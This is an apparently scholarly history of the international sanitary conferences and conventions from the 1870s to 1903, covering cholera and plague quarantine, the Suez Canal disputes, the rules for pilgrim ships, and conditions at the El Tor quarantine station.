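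A state could choose between quarantine and medical inspection. Suppose a steamer arrives from Bombay with two hundred people on board, one of them ill with cholera. Under quarantine, the port detains everybody for a fixed number of days. Under inspection, a doctor examines the passengers and crew, sends the sick person to an isolation hospital and has the cabin and clothing disinfected. The healthy passengers may then land, and the ship is delayed for hours instead of a week or more.

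Critics knew the weaknesses of both systems. Inspection missed people who had caught cholera but did not yet feel ill, and no laboratory test in 1874 could detect them. A port that relied on inspection needed good local doctors to spot later cases and a water supply that a missed case would not contaminate. Quarantine caught more of these people, but it held the healthy with the infected, which could spread the disease, and it gave captains and passengers strong reasons to lie.

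Britain preferred inspection, partly because it had been spending heavily on water and sewers and partly because of its shipping. Inspection also suited Britain's location, because a steamer from India took considerably longer to reach London than to reach Italy or southern France, and an infection had more time to appear before a British doctor came aboard. Southern ports had less warning, and many of their towns had worse water, so relying on inspection could be reckless in Naples even if it was safe enough in London.

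The compromise at Vienna allowed for these differences, which is probably why delegates could accept it. But it gave shipowners little certainty about what would happen at the next port. The same steamer could still land its passengers at once in one country and have to wait outside the harbour in another. The compromise narrowed the range of rules a captain might meet only if governments kept to it, and the conference produced no convention to bind them.

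The delegates also proposed a permanent international scientific commission on epidemics. Cabell later argued for such bodies on the grounds that epidemics may look different in different climates and soils, so doctors in separate countries will report observations that seem to contradict one another. A central group of experts could compare the reports and work out which contradictions were real. The cholera debate since 1851 had followed this pattern, with physicians from Malta, London and Constantinople generalising from what they saw at home. Governments never created the commission, and for the next three decades the only international forum on disease was a conference that a state had to call, usually after an epidemic had begun.

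The Vienna delegates had met to protect Europe from a disease they believed came from India, but their discussions also left out the main new route between the two, the Suez Canal, which had opened in 1869. Before then, passengers who took the short route from India left their ship at Suez, crossed Egypt by land and boarded another at Alexandria, which gave Egyptian health officers a chance to stop them. Once the canal opened, a steamer could go from Bombay to Marseilles or London without unloading anyone, and the canal became the one place through which nearly all of this traffic passed. Most of the ships were British. Governments did not reach a compromise on ships in the canal until 1892.

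### Washington, 1881

The fifth conference was the first held outside Europe and the Ottoman Empire, and its main subject was yellow fever. In 1878 an epidemic had killed thousands of people in the Mississippi valley. That October the American Public Health Association called on the federal government to invite other nations to help establish uniform international quarantine rules. In March 1879 Congress created a National Board of Health, which looked into whether this was possible.

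It found that the United States could not join a treaty of the kind the association wanted. Cabell explains that the federal government could keep an infected ship out of an American port, but had never claimed the right to let a ship in against the wishes of the local authorities, who granted free pratique. Washington could therefore promise stricter treatment of foreign ships, but not the easier treatment that shipping states wanted from a quarantine agreement.

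The board instead recommended a conference on a system for notifying other countries of disease in ports and the condition of ships leaving them. Congress agreed, and the conference opened on 5 January 1881. According to Cabell, twenty-three states took part besides the United States and Canada.

The United States most wanted a reliable certificate for each ship before it sailed. The authorities who issued bills of health had an obvious interest in calling their own port healthy, so the United States proposed that its own officials in foreign ports inspect the ship and the port and certify the result. A vessel leaving Havana for New Orleans, for example, would need the approval of an American representative in Havana. This would have dealt with the old problem of certificates that nobody trusted and moved the American health frontier overseas.

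Other governments refused to grant the power the United States asked for in 1881 because it offended their sovereignty. They did not want a foreign official inspecting ships in their harbours, perhaps ships under their own flag, and deciding whether their port was healthy. The objection was reasonable, but European governments had not applied it to the Ottoman Empire. France already exercised the same power in the Levant through physicians posted to Turkey and Egypt in the 1840s, whose job was to decide what a ship's bill of health should say when it left.

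Several colleagues proposed international sanitary commissions for particular purposes, and the American delegates argued and voted against them. Cabell was embarrassed by this and used his paper to explain it. He thought such commissions would be a great advance, but Congress had limited the conference to notification, and the delegation feared that extra schemes would make the main one fail.

Delegates planned international agencies in Vienna and Havana to collect news of epidemics and pass it on to other governments, but neither agency came into existence. Vienna was well placed to gather reports of cholera from the east, and Havana to follow yellow fever in the Caribbean.

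Governments had a commercial reason to delay notification, even though it only required them to tell the truth and so seemed less demanding than quarantine. A port that reported its first cases promptly could expect other countries to detain its ships immediately, while a port that kept quiet might trade normally for several more weeks. The agencies would have had no power over how other states reacted, so they could not have protected an honest port.

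Carlos Finlay, a Cuban physician attending on behalf of Spain, suggested to the conference that yellow fever needed some independent agent to carry it from a sick person to a healthy one. That August, in Havana, he identified the agent as a mosquito. Almost nobody took him seriously until American army doctors confirmed the theory in 1900. His theory implied that much of the disinfection of cargo and clothing against yellow fever had been useless, as had quarantine at any port where local mosquitoes could reach the ship.

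### Koch's discovery and its critics

Cholera reached Egypt in 1883, and Germany and France both sent scientists to investigate it. Howard-Jones correctly dates Robert Koch's expedition to 1883, while Huber gives 1882. In Alexandria Koch found a curved bacterium in the intestines of people who had died of cholera. The epidemic there was already fading, so he went to Calcutta, where he grew the organism in pure culture and also found it in a water tank used by people with the disease. He announced his results early in 1884. Pacini had seen the same organism but had not cultured it.

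Koch's evidence was incomplete. To prove that a microbe causes a disease, a bacteriologist would ideally give a pure culture to a healthy animal and produce the disease. Koch tried this and failed, because the animals he used do not naturally catch cholera. His case rested on finding the bacterium regularly in cholera patients and not in other people. This looks convincing today, but in 1884 a critic could still argue that the bacterium was a result of cholera rather than its cause.

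Max von Pettenkofer, the leading German authority on hygiene, accepted that some germ was involved in cholera but thought it became dangerous only after changing in suitable soil. In 1892 he drank a culture of Koch's bacteria to prove this and suffered only mild diarrhoea. The British government sent two scientists to India, Edward Klein and Heneage Gibbes, who reported that people were drinking from a tank containing the bacterium without getting cholera. Their observation was probably accurate, because many people who swallow the bacterium have few or no symptoms, but nobody understood this yet.

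Britain had commercial as well as scientific reasons to welcome these doubts. Koch completed his work in Calcutta, under British rule, in 1884, and the evidence suggests that British authorities allowed the research and then worked hard to discredit its result. Huber's claim that Britain prevented bacteriological research in India altogether is therefore too strong for that year.

Early enthusiasts on the other side also acted on incomplete evidence. Huber describes research done largely by trial and error during an epidemic, and governments that adopted isolation, sterilisation and disinfection before anyone had fully tested them. Koch had identified the bacterium, but he had not shown how long a healthy-looking passenger should wait in quarantine or whether disinfecting a trunk of clothes made any difference.

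### Rome, 1885

In 1884 cholera spread through southern France and Italy and killed thousands of people in Naples alone. The Italian government invited other states to a conference in Rome, which opened in May 1885. Koch, who had identified the cholera bacillus little more than a year earlier, attended as a German delegate. Yet, as Howard-Jones points out, the printed proceedings do not mention the bacillus.

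The omission was largely due to the delegates of Britain and British India, who got the conference to leave aside theoretical discussion of the causes of cholera. Because the two had separate delegates, the government that most wanted to limit controls on traffic from India could make its case twice. There was a practical reason to avoid theory, since delegates in 1851 had spent months on it and gone home without a working treaty. But avoiding it also meant that nobody could use Koch's findings to argue for stricter treatment of ships from India, even though Koch was there to defend them.

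Yet the delegates hardly needed Koch's work to justify inspecting ships. They had agreed since 1866 that people carried cholera out of India, which made every ship from an infected Indian port a possible danger. His work would have been more useful for arguing that water supplies should be cleaned. A bacterium living in a Calcutta tank was a strong reason to clean the tank, which was the government of India's responsibility.

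The practical dispute was over the Suez Canal. Britain wanted its steamers from India to pass through without stopping for inspection, and argued that a ship on its way to a British port was no threat to the countries it sailed past. Mediterranean governments replied that they would bear part of the risk of Britain's faster voyages, because a ship with cholera on board could infect people in the canal zone or have to put into one of their own ports in an emergency.

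Huber sees great-power rivalry behind much of the argument. France and Germany had fought a war in 1870–71, and their delegates could barely hide their hostility, but they united against Britain, hoping to "force England to reckon with Europe a little more". Britain then withdrew from the debates. The conference adjourned in June, supposedly until the autumn, and never met again. It had also revived the idea of an international notification agency, which lapsed with the rest of its work.

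States went on making their own rules. Ersoy and colleagues describe an Ottoman order, issued as cholera approached Bucharest, that turned away ships that had not completed quarantine at Constantinople or at Anadolu Kavağı, on the Bosphorus. Municipal police were to stop vessels and passengers without proper papers. They date the order to October 1866, just after the Constantinople conference, but the document's date in the Muslim calendar, 15 Muharram 1304, corresponds to October 1886.

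## The conventions of 1892–1903 and what they required

The Venice conference of 1892 began with the dispute over the Suez Canal that had broken up the previous conference in Rome. It produced a convention that governments finally ratified. Three more conventions followed by 1897, and a conference in Paris merged all four into a single text in 1903. These conferences succeeded partly because each attempted less. The drafts of 1851 had covered ports all around the Mediterranean, while the 1892 convention dealt with only one disease in the Suez Canal.

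### Venice, 1892

Austria-Hungary proposed a conference to settle whether British ships had to stop at Suez for inspection, and the delegates met in Venice in January 1892.

Germ theory made a compromise easier. Britain had kept the theory out of the discussion at Rome, but it was now an argument for letting British ships through. If a bacterium caused cholera, health officers could try to kill it instead of holding the whole ship. According to *The past and present of pandemic management*, the delegates saw bacteriological analysis, steam sterilisation and medical inspection as ways to relax quarantine and keep trade moving. The Italian delegate, Count d'Arco, wanted a system with "the least possible interference with the freedom of communication and commerce".

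The convention classed a ship as healthy if there had been no cholera on board, suspected if there had been cases but none in the last seven days, and infected if there had been at least one in that time. The delegates chose seven days because they took cholera's incubation period to be five and added two for safety.

A suspected or infected ship could pass through the Suez Canal in quarantine, without contact with the shore, if it carried a doctor and a disinfecting stove, a chamber in which steam killed germs in clothing and bedding. An infected ship first had to land its patients and disinfect the affected part of the vessel. Officials detained ships that had neither doctor nor stove at Moses' Wells, a station across the water from Suez.

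The main concession to Britain was that a ship with a doctor and a disinfection stove could have cholera on board and still lose very little time. The large British mail and passenger lines could afford both. Other governments gained an inspection at Suez, which Britain had resisted. The delegates also cut the number of Egyptian members on the Alexandria sanitary council. Britain had occupied Egypt in 1882, and the French suspected that those members would vote as Britain wished. Distrust between Britain and France thus reduced Egypt's influence over its own ports.

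Most of the delegates signed on 30 January, but Britain held back. British, French and Austrian representatives continued to negotiate and on 9 June signed a supplementary record of their agreement, listed in the British archives as the *Proces-Verbal relative to the Sanitary Conference of Venice of January 30, 1892*. Britain signed the convention itself on 6 July and ratified it on 2 August, according to UK Parliament's *International Sanitary Convention (1892)*, a register of the parties and dates. Ratification was quick after forty years in which governments had ratified almost nothing. Twelve of the fourteen parties ratified between 30 July and 9 August, followed by the Ottoman Empire in February 1893, with a reservation, and Portugal that November.

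The arrangement had an obvious weakness, because officials at Suez relied heavily on the word of the ship's doctor, whose salary the shipping company usually paid. A doctor who reported a doubtful case of diarrhoea as cholera would cost his employer money. The Mediterranean governments accepted this risk in return for a rule that Britain would keep.

### Hamburg and the Dresden convention

Within weeks of these ratifications, cholera reached Hamburg, Germany's largest port, and killed about 8,600 people. Hamburg drank unfiltered water from the Elbe. The neighbouring town of Altona drew its water downstream of Hamburg's sewers but filtered it, and had far fewer deaths. The comparison was at least as good as Snow's in London, and this time Koch was there to explain it.

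The city's officials, worried about trade, waited several days to admit that the disease was cholera. Other governments then chose their own restrictions. Some banned goods, some stopped travellers at the border, and the United States ordered a twenty-day quarantine for ships carrying immigrants. The old notification problem, which combined late reporting with excessive restrictions, had recurred in full within a single month.

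Nineteen states sent delegates to Dresden in March 1893. The convention they produced required each government to tell the others when a cholera outbreak had established itself on its territory. The government had to report where and when the outbreak began, how many people had fallen ill or died, and what it was doing about it, and then send updates at least once a week.

In return, the convention limited what the other governments could do:

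- They could restrict arrivals only from the affected district, not from the whole country, and had to stop once five days had passed without a new case.
- They could prohibit or disinfect only a short list of goods that might carry infection, chiefly used clothing, bedding and rags.
- At land borders they could hold travellers who showed symptoms of cholera. They had to let the others continue, though local doctors could watch them for five days at their destination.
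- A healthy ship was to receive free pratique at once, whatever its bill of health said.

The new rules were a better bargain than the Americans had offered at Washington in 1881, because ports that reported disease honestly could now expect neighbouring countries to keep their restrictions short and local. But the rules were still weak at the start of an outbreak. Each government decided for itself when scattered cases had become an established outbreak, and no other state could check, so Hamburg's officials could have kept quiet for the same few days under the new rules.

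Under the convention, governments also kept the right to take special measures against gypsies, vagrants, emigrants and anyone who crossed a border in a large group. This exception was based on who people were, rather than on the convention's usual criteria of illness or arrival from an infected place. A first-class passenger from an infected district could therefore expect a short medical inspection, while a Russian family on its way to a ship for America had no such protection.

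The delegates also did not require any city to filter its water, although Altona's experience had just shown how effective filtering could be. The convention covered states' obligations to one another, not a government's duties to its own townspeople.

Ten states signed the convention on 15 April 1893. Britain joined in July, and governments deposited their ratifications in Berlin on 1 February 1894, according to a notice in Hansard.

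### Paris, 1894

The next conference met in Paris in February 1894 to discuss the Mecca pilgrimage and the Persian Gulf. It produced the most detailed rules so far, including an ordinance on pilgrim ships with 42 articles. *International Sanitary Convention* (UK Treaty Series, 1899) gives the rules in English.

Whether a vessel counted as a pilgrim ship depended on its passengers' class. A ship was exempt from the rules if it carried fewer than one "lower class" pilgrim per 100 tons of gross tonnage, and "upper class" pilgrims did not count. A 4,000-ton steamer could thus take 39 poor pilgrims and any number of rich ones to Jeddah as an ordinary ship, but a fortieth poor pilgrim made it a pilgrim ship. The rule may have used class as a rough guide to overcrowding, which did spread disease, but it could have used passengers per square metre, as other parts of the same ordinance did.

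Controls began in the port of departure. A doctor had to examine every passenger individually, on shore and by daylight, and stop anyone with cholera or suspicious diarrhoea from boarding. If there was cholera in the port, pilgrims had to spend five days under observation in groups before they embarked. Britain and the Netherlands obtained an exception that let their colonies' ships complete the five days at sea. Ships from British India could do this between the examination at departure and a second one at Aden, and ships from the Dutch East Indies could do it on the outward voyage. The exception saved the colonial authorities from building and running observation camps, but it also meant that anyone already infected would fall ill on a crowded ship, where he could infect others.

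Pilgrims also had to prove, where local circumstances permitted, that they could afford the round trip and their stay. This requirement addressed poverty more than cholera, though destitute pilgrims stranded in the Hejaz were at greater risk of disease and caused problems for several governments.

Many of the rules on board would have protected the pilgrims themselves. Only steamships could carry them. The ship needed:

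- 1.5 square metres of space for each person between decks, with at least 1.8 metres of headroom;
- five litres of drinking water a day for every pilgrim, free, from closed tanks with taps or pumps;
- equipment to distil the same amount for everyone on board, including the crew;
- one latrine for every hundred passengers, which the crew had to disinfect three times a day;
- an infirmary with room for 5 per cent of the pilgrims;
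- a qualified doctor if it carried 100 pilgrims or more, and a second if it carried over 1,000.

On pilgrim ships, the delegates did control cholera at its source, by requiring clean water from a closed tank. They required more of ship captains in the Indian Ocean than the Dresden convention had of the city of Hamburg.

The fines were in Turkish pounds, each worth about 18 British shillings. A captain who carried more than 100 pilgrims without a qualified doctor risked a fine of 300 pounds, and one who took too many pilgrims paid 5 pounds for each pilgrim over the limit. If he failed to provide the water, food or fuel he had promised, he owed 2 pounds to the pilgrim concerned, who had to prove that he had asked for it and not received it.

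Ottoman health officers could record an offence but could not simply collect the fine. They sent the papers to the consul of the country whose flag the ship flew, and the consul held the money. If the captain disputed the charge, a commission of foreign consuls in Constantinople decided the case, and the captain's consul had a vote. The convention thus extended the principle of the capitulations to sea captains.

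All ships bringing pilgrims from the south had to stop at Kamaran, an island near the southern end of the Red Sea, while ships going north from the Hejaz stopped at El Tor in Sinai. The convention listed what each station should contain, including rails, ice machines and a bacteriological laboratory. It also called for the "complete evacuation" of Kamaran "by its inhabitants". The English text lists this first among the improvements to the station and does not specify where the islanders should go or who should compensate them.

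Delegates of thirteen states, including Persia, signed the convention on 3 April 1894. The Ottoman Empire, which ruled Jeddah, Mecca and Kamaran, did not sign. A committee of the Constantinople sanitary council was to supervise the work, with three Ottoman members and one representative for each foreign power that had joined the conventions. An Ottoman member would preside and could break ties, though ties were unlikely with so many foreign votes. The Ottoman government was to continue sharing the cost with the council.

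Britain refused the annex on health inspection in the Persian Gulf, where its ships carried much of the trade, and in October 1897 the other governments agreed that the annex would not bind British or British Indian vessels. Persia had signed the treaty to protect the Gulf, but the inspection rules there did not apply to the ships of the region's leading naval power. Britain also exempted its self-governing colonies, among them Canada, New Zealand and those in Australia, unless they asked to join, but India was not given this choice. The convention had allowed governments one year to ratify, but they did not deposit their ratifications until June 1898.

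### One cholera case on two ships

A hypothetical voyage shows how the Venice and Paris rules worked together. A steamer leaves Bombay in 1899, when both conventions are in force. (The example ignores the plague in Bombay that year.) Only one passenger falls ill with cholera, four days before the ship reaches its first health station. Because the case is less than seven days old, the ship counts as infected under both conventions.

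If a mail ship bound for England had a patient on board and carried a doctor and a disinfection stove, it stopped near Suez, where the patient went ashore to a hospital. According to a contemporary account of the plague rules, held by the National Library of Scotland, people who had touched the patient or infected articles also had to land, and these rules followed those of 1892. The crew disinfected the patient's cabin and bedding. The other passengers stayed on board, and the ship went through the canal without contact with the shore.

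By the time the ship reaches England, nearly two weeks later, more than seven days have passed since the last case. Anyone who caught cholera from the patient before he landed is unlikely to still be incubating it. England had officially replaced quarantine against cholera with medical inspection in 1873, as the Port of London's medical officer, William Collingridge, recalled in his lectures on *Quarantine* (1897). A doctor comes aboard, finds nobody ill and lets the passengers go home.

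If the same steamer is carrying 1,000 pilgrims to Jeddah, its owner must provide 1,500 square metres of space, ten latrines, an infirmary for fifty people, 5,000 litres of drinking water a day, a doctor and a stove before it leaves. The ship stops at Kamaran, where everyone lands. The patient goes to a hospital, and the staff divide the others into groups as small as possible and disinfect their clothes and utensils. The healthy pilgrims stay for five days, or somewhat less if the last case is already several days old.

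The pilgrims then sail for Jeddah, where a doctor examines them again on board. If he finds a single new case, or one has appeared on the way, the ship must go back to Kamaran and begin again. The convention set no limit on how often this could happen. The pilgrimage takes place on fixed days, so a second detention could make people who had saved for years miss it.

| | Mail ship to England | Pilgrim ship to Jeddah |
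|---|---|---|
| First health stop | Near Suez | Kamaran |
| Who must land | The patient and close contacts | Everybody |
| Delay for healthy passengers | The time needed to land people and disinfect | Normally five days |
| Next examination | At the English port | On board at Jeddah |
| If a new case appears before landing | The English port isolates the patient | The ship returns to Kamaran |
| Main costs | The owner pays for doctor, stove and lost time | The owner pays for the same; pilgrims pay health dues in the ticket price and buy food at the station |

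Some of this difference has a medical reason. The mail passengers had almost two more weeks at sea, during which any infection would become apparent. The pilgrims were much closer to their crowded destination, so five days on an island could protect other pilgrims as well as Europe.

Distance does not fully explain why the convention treated pilgrim ships more strictly than mail ships. A mail ship with a doctor and a disinfection stove could continue its voyage because officials assumed that it could deal with infection on board. Pilgrim ships were required to carry both as well, but all their passengers still had to land and wait.

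On the return journey, pilgrims who had been in the same place and run the same risk faced different rules depending on their destination. Those going home to India had a medical examination and disinfection at Jeddah, and the convention required no period of observation. Those going north, towards Egypt and the Mediterranean, had to stop at El Tor. If there had been cholera anywhere in the Hejaz that season, even on a different ship, they stayed for seven full days after disinfection, and a new case in their section of the camp restarted the count.

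### India and the emigrants

At the Paris conference, Henri Monod, who directed public health at the French interior ministry, attacked Britain's record in India. He pointed out that registered cholera deaths there had risen from 318,228 in 1878 to 721,938 in 1892. Europe was spending heavily to keep out a disease that Britain, in his view, was failing to reduce in the country where it began.

James Cuningham, a British delegate who had once headed the Indian medical department, replied with a defence of the British record. In *Cholera: What Can the State Do to Prevent It?* (1884), he had argued that quarantine was useless and that governments should rely on local sanitary improvement. He and Monod therefore disagreed about whether ships carried cholera to Europe, but both believed that India needed cleaner towns. Cuningham's theory made his defence awkward. Because he thought local conditions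 mattered most, the 721,938 deaths reflected worse on the Indian government under his theory than under Monod's.

Monod's figures need some caution because they count registered deaths, and better registration raises the count even if the same number of people die. The population had also grown, though much less than deaths, which rose 127 per cent. More importantly, cholera in India varied greatly from year to year, and 1892 was an exceptionally bad year, when the disease also spread through Persia and Russia to Hamburg. Two years that far apart cannot establish a trend, but the figures do show that cholera was killing hundreds of thousands of Indians a year after more than three decades of direct rule by the British Crown. Even the lower figure is about 37 times the number of deaths in Hamburg.

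France's conduct weakens the attack. Monod signed the convention, as did Cuningham, and its rules for India cover only the ports, the pilgrims and their ships. It does not require anyone to clean a tank or lay a drain in India. The delegates may have thought they could not get Britain to agree to such a requirement. It would also have set an inconvenient precedent for France, which also ruled colonies with bad water.

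The American delegates in Paris proposed controls on European emigrants before they sailed. Every year steamers took hundreds of thousands of poor Europeans to the United States in crowded quarters, and in 1892 ships from Hamburg had brought cholera to New York harbour. To the Americans, an emigrant ship from Hamburg was much like a pilgrim ship from Bombay, because both carried many poor people, close together, from an infected port to another country.

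The proposal failed. The European delegates could reply that they had come to discuss the pilgrimage and the Gulf, and that emigrants, unlike pilgrims, did not all converge on one town with little water. Those distinctions are fair, but they would not justify leaving emigrants out of a general system of inspection at departure. In Dresden, European governments had kept the right to take special measures against emigrants who might bring cholera into their own countries, yet they were unwilling to accept a common duty to examine emigrants on departure. The United States did not sign the Paris convention.

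### Venice, 1897

Plague had been absent from western Europe for so long that the conventions of 1892–94 dealt only with cholera. Then doctors identified plague in Bombay in September 1896. *The Third Plague Pandemic in Europe* reports that two sailors from Bombay died of it on a ship in London that year, and that their deaths alarmed European officials into calling a conference. The conference opened in Venice in February 1897.

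The delegates kept the system of 1892 but changed its time limits. According to another account in the National Library of Scotland, they took the incubation period of plague to be ten days, compared with five for cholera. They again added two days, so a ship counted as infected if it had had plague on board within twelve days of arrival, and as suspected if its last case was earlier.

The ten-day period created a problem at Suez. A fast steamer could get there from Bombay in about ten days, sometimes less, so a healthy ship might arrive before the period was over. If ships had to wait there, faster ones would be detained longer, as under the 1851 regulations. The solution was to let a ship pass through the canal in quarantine and finish the ten days in the Mediterranean. It could take on coal and passengers at Port Said, provided there was no contact with the shore. A ship going as far as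 Marseilles would finish the period at sea, without having to wait in port.

The convention brought back a longer list of "susceptible" goods, a category that Bowring had ridiculed fifty years earlier, but this time each government could choose whether to admit them. The delegates also replaced land quarantine with disinfection. Merchants therefore gained less certainty about their cargoes than travellers did about their journeys, because one port might refuse a bale of rags that another would accept.

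The British medical press considered Venice a national victory. In May 1897 the journal *The Hospital* congratulated the British delegate, Richard Thorne Thorne, on persuading sixteen powers to accept British methods. Its editorial, *The Fumigation of an Ambassador*, was prompted by an embarrassing incident in British Columbia, where health officials had just stopped a Chinese envoy on his way to Queen Victoria's jubilee and proposed to fumigate him because his ship had had a case of smallpox. The journal had reason to praise Thorne Thorne, since Britain had wanted inspection and disinfection since the 1870s. But the ten-day period and the longer list of goods were hardly British methods, and British Columbia, though under the British flag, was still ignoring the methods Britain favored.

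A more serious problem was that the rules of 1897 concentrated on sick people and their belongings, while plague spreads mainly through the fleas of infected rats. A ship could land its patients, disinfect their cabins and count its twelve days correctly while infected rats ran down the mooring ropes. The delegates in Venice could not have solved this, because the evidence about fleas came later. Alexandre Yersin had identified the bacterium in Hong Kong in 1894, but, as with cholera, the laboratory discovery had not shown them how the disease spread.

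Eighteen states signed the plague convention on 19 March 1897. Under the text in the University of Oregon's *International Sanitary Convention for preventing the introduction and spread of the Plague*, a state could leave at the end of a five-year term without ending the convention for the others. Ratification was again slow and uneven. Britain ratified in March 1898, Russia that July and Switzerland in December, according to the UK Parliament's *International Sanitary Convention (1897)*.

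### The single text of 1903

By 1900 a shipowner had to deal with four conventions, each with its own time periods. Some states had joined all four and others only one or two. In autumn 1903 delegates met in Paris to revise and combine them into one convention of 184 articles.

The preamble in the UK Treaty Series (1907) names plague and cholera as the diseases to keep out. The delegates did little more about yellow fever than recommend that governments update their rules to reflect the new knowledge about mosquitoes. The list of parties had grown beyond Europe, and the University of Oregon's *International Sanitary Convention on Cholera and the Plague* includes Brazil and the United States. It also lists Egypt, whose ruler, the Khedive, took part "in accordance with the powers" given to him by the Ottoman Sultan's decrees. Egypt had been absent in 1851 and was now a party in its own name,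 though it was still under British occupation and, formally, Ottoman rule.

Much of the content was familiar. Neighbouring countries still had to limit their restrictions to the affected area, but a government now had to report its first confirmed cases of plague or cholera at once, which was stricter than the Dresden rule. Officials could treat only contaminated goods as dangerous, and no longer all wool or all cotton. A ship now counted as infected for seven days after its last case of plague, down from twelve, which matched the existing period for cholera.

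The convention also distinguished two ways to treat healthy passengers from an infected ship. Under observation, they stayed on board or in a health station until the period ended. Under surveillance, they received free pratique and went where they liked, while doctors at their destination checked on them. Surveillance was much easier to bear, but it required a fixed address, a reliable postal service and a local doctor. Pilgrims travelling between crowded ports usually could not meet these conditions, so the same rule was likely to keep them in a camp while letting a merchant go home to Manchester.

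In the most important medical change, the delegates accepted that rats spread plague and called for killing them on ships. This gave port officials a measure that actually reduced the risk. It also shifted part of the burden from passengers to shipowners, who had to empty and fumigate their holds.

In *The globalization of public health*, the legal scholar David Fidler finds that 131 of the 184 articles in the 1903 convention, or 71 per cent, concern places or events outside Europe. This is good evidence of where the delegates thought the danger lay and where they wanted others to do the work. Cholera had killed thousands in Hamburg, Naples and Marseilles within the previous twenty years, yet most of the convention was about the Red Sea, Egypt, the pilgrimage and the Persian Gulf.

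The article count is much weaker evidence of how the burden fell, because it weights every article equally. The duty to report an outbreak bound France and Germany as much as any other state, and it mattered more than a dozen articles on latrines and deck space. Some subjects also needed more words. European ports already had doctors, hospitals and health laws, so a convention could briefly list what they must not do, while a station on a desert island needed instructions for everything from its landing stage to its cemetery.

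Many of the 131 articles restrained Europeans. British and French companies owned most of the steamers that had to stop at Suez, and European captains were among those who had to provide each pilgrim with five litres of water. Only the content and enforcement of an article about a place outside Europe can show whether it protected the people there, exploited them or did both.

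## How the rules were applied to pilgrims, ships and host states

The sanitary conventions weighed most heavily on pilgrims returning from Mecca. Those bound for Egypt or the Mediterranean had to stop at El Tor, a quarantine station on the Sinai coast about 120 miles south of Suez. Egypt opened it in 1877 to stop cholera from reaching the Suez Canal. According to The Lausanne Project, a history website, it mainly handled pilgrims from the Ottoman Empire, North Africa and southern Russia. Pilgrims from India and South-East Asia went through Kamaran instead.

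### A stay at El Tor

*Hitching a Ride* (Baron 2023) follows two women, Aida and Fatma, who landed at the El Tor quarantine station in 1902. There was cholera in Mecca that year, and about 40,000 pilgrims passed through the station. Historians know the women's first names only because scientists used them to label the bacteria in their stools. Baron reconstructs most of their stay from official descriptions, so her account shows how the station was supposed to work.

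A tug towed the pilgrims to one of three disinfecting stations, where staff separated the women from the men. Each pilgrim undressed and put their clothes and belongings into a numbered sack, which went into an oven for twenty minutes. They put on sterilised gowns and took a shower or a seawater bath. A doctor then checked each person's pulse, glands and tongue, and separated the sick from the healthy. Women saw a woman doctor, such as Bonté Elgood, an Englishwoman who had joined the Egyptian quarantine board in 1900.

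The healthy pilgrims walked or took a train to the camp. Each section was 200 metres long and 50 wide and held up to 600 people, six to a tent. Huber writes that the wire fences were three metres high and that an empty section separated each group from the next. Soldiers surrounded the camp, with Bedouin guards further out. The camp had piped water, a shop and a café where pilgrims bought their food.

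A doctor examined everyone twice a day. Anyone with symptoms went to an isolation tent and then to a wooden hut. Aida died there on the third day of her illness. Doctors in 1902 could do little for her because they lacked the fluid replacement methods that save most cholera patients today. Fatma recovered and eventually left.

According to Huber, healthy people had to stay for at least fifteen days after the last case. This was more than twice the seven days in the 1894 convention, so the Egyptian board may have kept an older, stricter rule in cholera years. Because each new case restarted the count, one on the fourteenth day could keep several hundred healthy people there for another fifteen days.

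The rule also made overcrowding almost certain in a bad year. The original station could hold 6,000 people. If each stayed for fifteen days, the station could admit an average of 400 a day, but pilgrims arrived in shiploads of 500 or 1,000.

### Official reports and travellers' accounts

Marc Armand Ruffer, a bacteriologist and the president of the Egyptian quarantine board, described the El Tor quarantine station to the Epidemiological Society of London in December 1899. He was pleased with its equipment, which included a bacteriological laboratory, running water, a telephone and a railway. He thought the measures for pilgrims "fairly satisfactory", partly because he considered the pilgrims "so to speak, in our power" and their time of little importance.

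Ruffer was more critical of the conventions than of his own station. He was astonished at how easily "gentlemen sitting comfortably in Venice and elsewhere" ordered the disinfection of thousands of people. Many pilgrims were also traders and brought large amounts of luggage, all of which his staff had to disinfect. Others had diarrhoea from different causes, and no laboratory could test the stools of hundreds of people at a time. He doubted that science could determine how long to hold pilgrims, and concluded that the only real safeguard was to watch them after they got home.

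John Long, a consul-general in Egypt, wrote in 1902 that the El Tor station could process more than 100 pilgrims an hour. At that rate, a ship carrying 1,000 would take up to ten hours. Huber calls Long British, but Baron identifies him as the American consul-general and finds that his report drew closely on a description in the Egyptian newspaper *Al-Ahram*. The report is therefore weak confirmation of Ruffer's, though Huber treats it as a second official report praising El Tor.

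Travellers described a very different place. Mohammad Sadiq, an Egyptian pilgrim, found disorder, damaged tents and, in one tent, a decaying corpse. Mohammad Hosayn Farahani, a Persian who made the pilgrimage in 1885–86, complained of exorbitant fees and said the rules were easy to get round. Others complained of brackish water, bad food and a shortage of tents.

Justin Karlinski, a visiting physician, supported the complaints about water. *The past and present of pandemic management* recounts his 1891 report that the camp's drinking-water containers held more than two million germs per cubic centimetre. This count suggests that the station was giving very dirty water to people it was holding because of a waterborne disease, though it does not prove that cholera was present, since most bacteria in water are harmless.

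The accounts may disagree partly because Farahani and Karlinski saw the station before Ruffer described it. By 1900 it had a new laboratory and dispensary. But Ruffer ran the station, and may have judged it more favorably than the pilgrims who had to drink its water.

Accounts of the cost are easier to reconcile. Ruffer wrote that the Egyptian government had paid for the arrangements, while pilgrims complained about how much each of them had to pay. Both could be true if the government paid for the buildings and machinery and pilgrims paid charges for their stay. Pilgrims also had to buy food from sellers who had no competition inside the fence.

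By 1902 the station also employed nurses. One of them wrote about El Tor that August for the nursing supplement of a London medical weekly, *The Hospital. Nursing Section (1902)*. The editor's summary mentions great heat, too many patients for the nurses to rest, and some patients who said they wanted to die and resisted attempts to save them. The editor presented this last point as a difficulty for the nurses, but it also suggests how miserable some of the patients were.

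The doctors did research at the El Tor station, which Ruffer called "an immense field for pathological research". Elgood published a study of dysentery based on four years of treating patients there, and worked with a Greek colleague on faster ways to identify the cholera bacterium. Quicker tests could have shortened detention for later travellers, but the pilgrims had not come to take part in experiments and could not leave.

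### The revolts

Huber writes that in 1877 the Egyptian army put down a revolt by pilgrims against the supervisors of the camp at El Tor. Concepcion (2023), in *From Autonomy to Internationalism*, describes one in January 1878 by pilgrims on the steamship *Achilles*. That season's pilgrimage took place in December 1877, so both may be describing the same revolt.

The account of the *Achilles* comes from its doctor, Potts. He wrote that the pilgrims had waited 28 days without a bill of health or any clear idea of when they could leave, because a quarantine official claimed that six people on board had died of cholera. Food and water were so expensive that pilgrims were starving. They had little shelter from hot days and freezing nights. Eventually they fought the officials, and the ship left for Suez.

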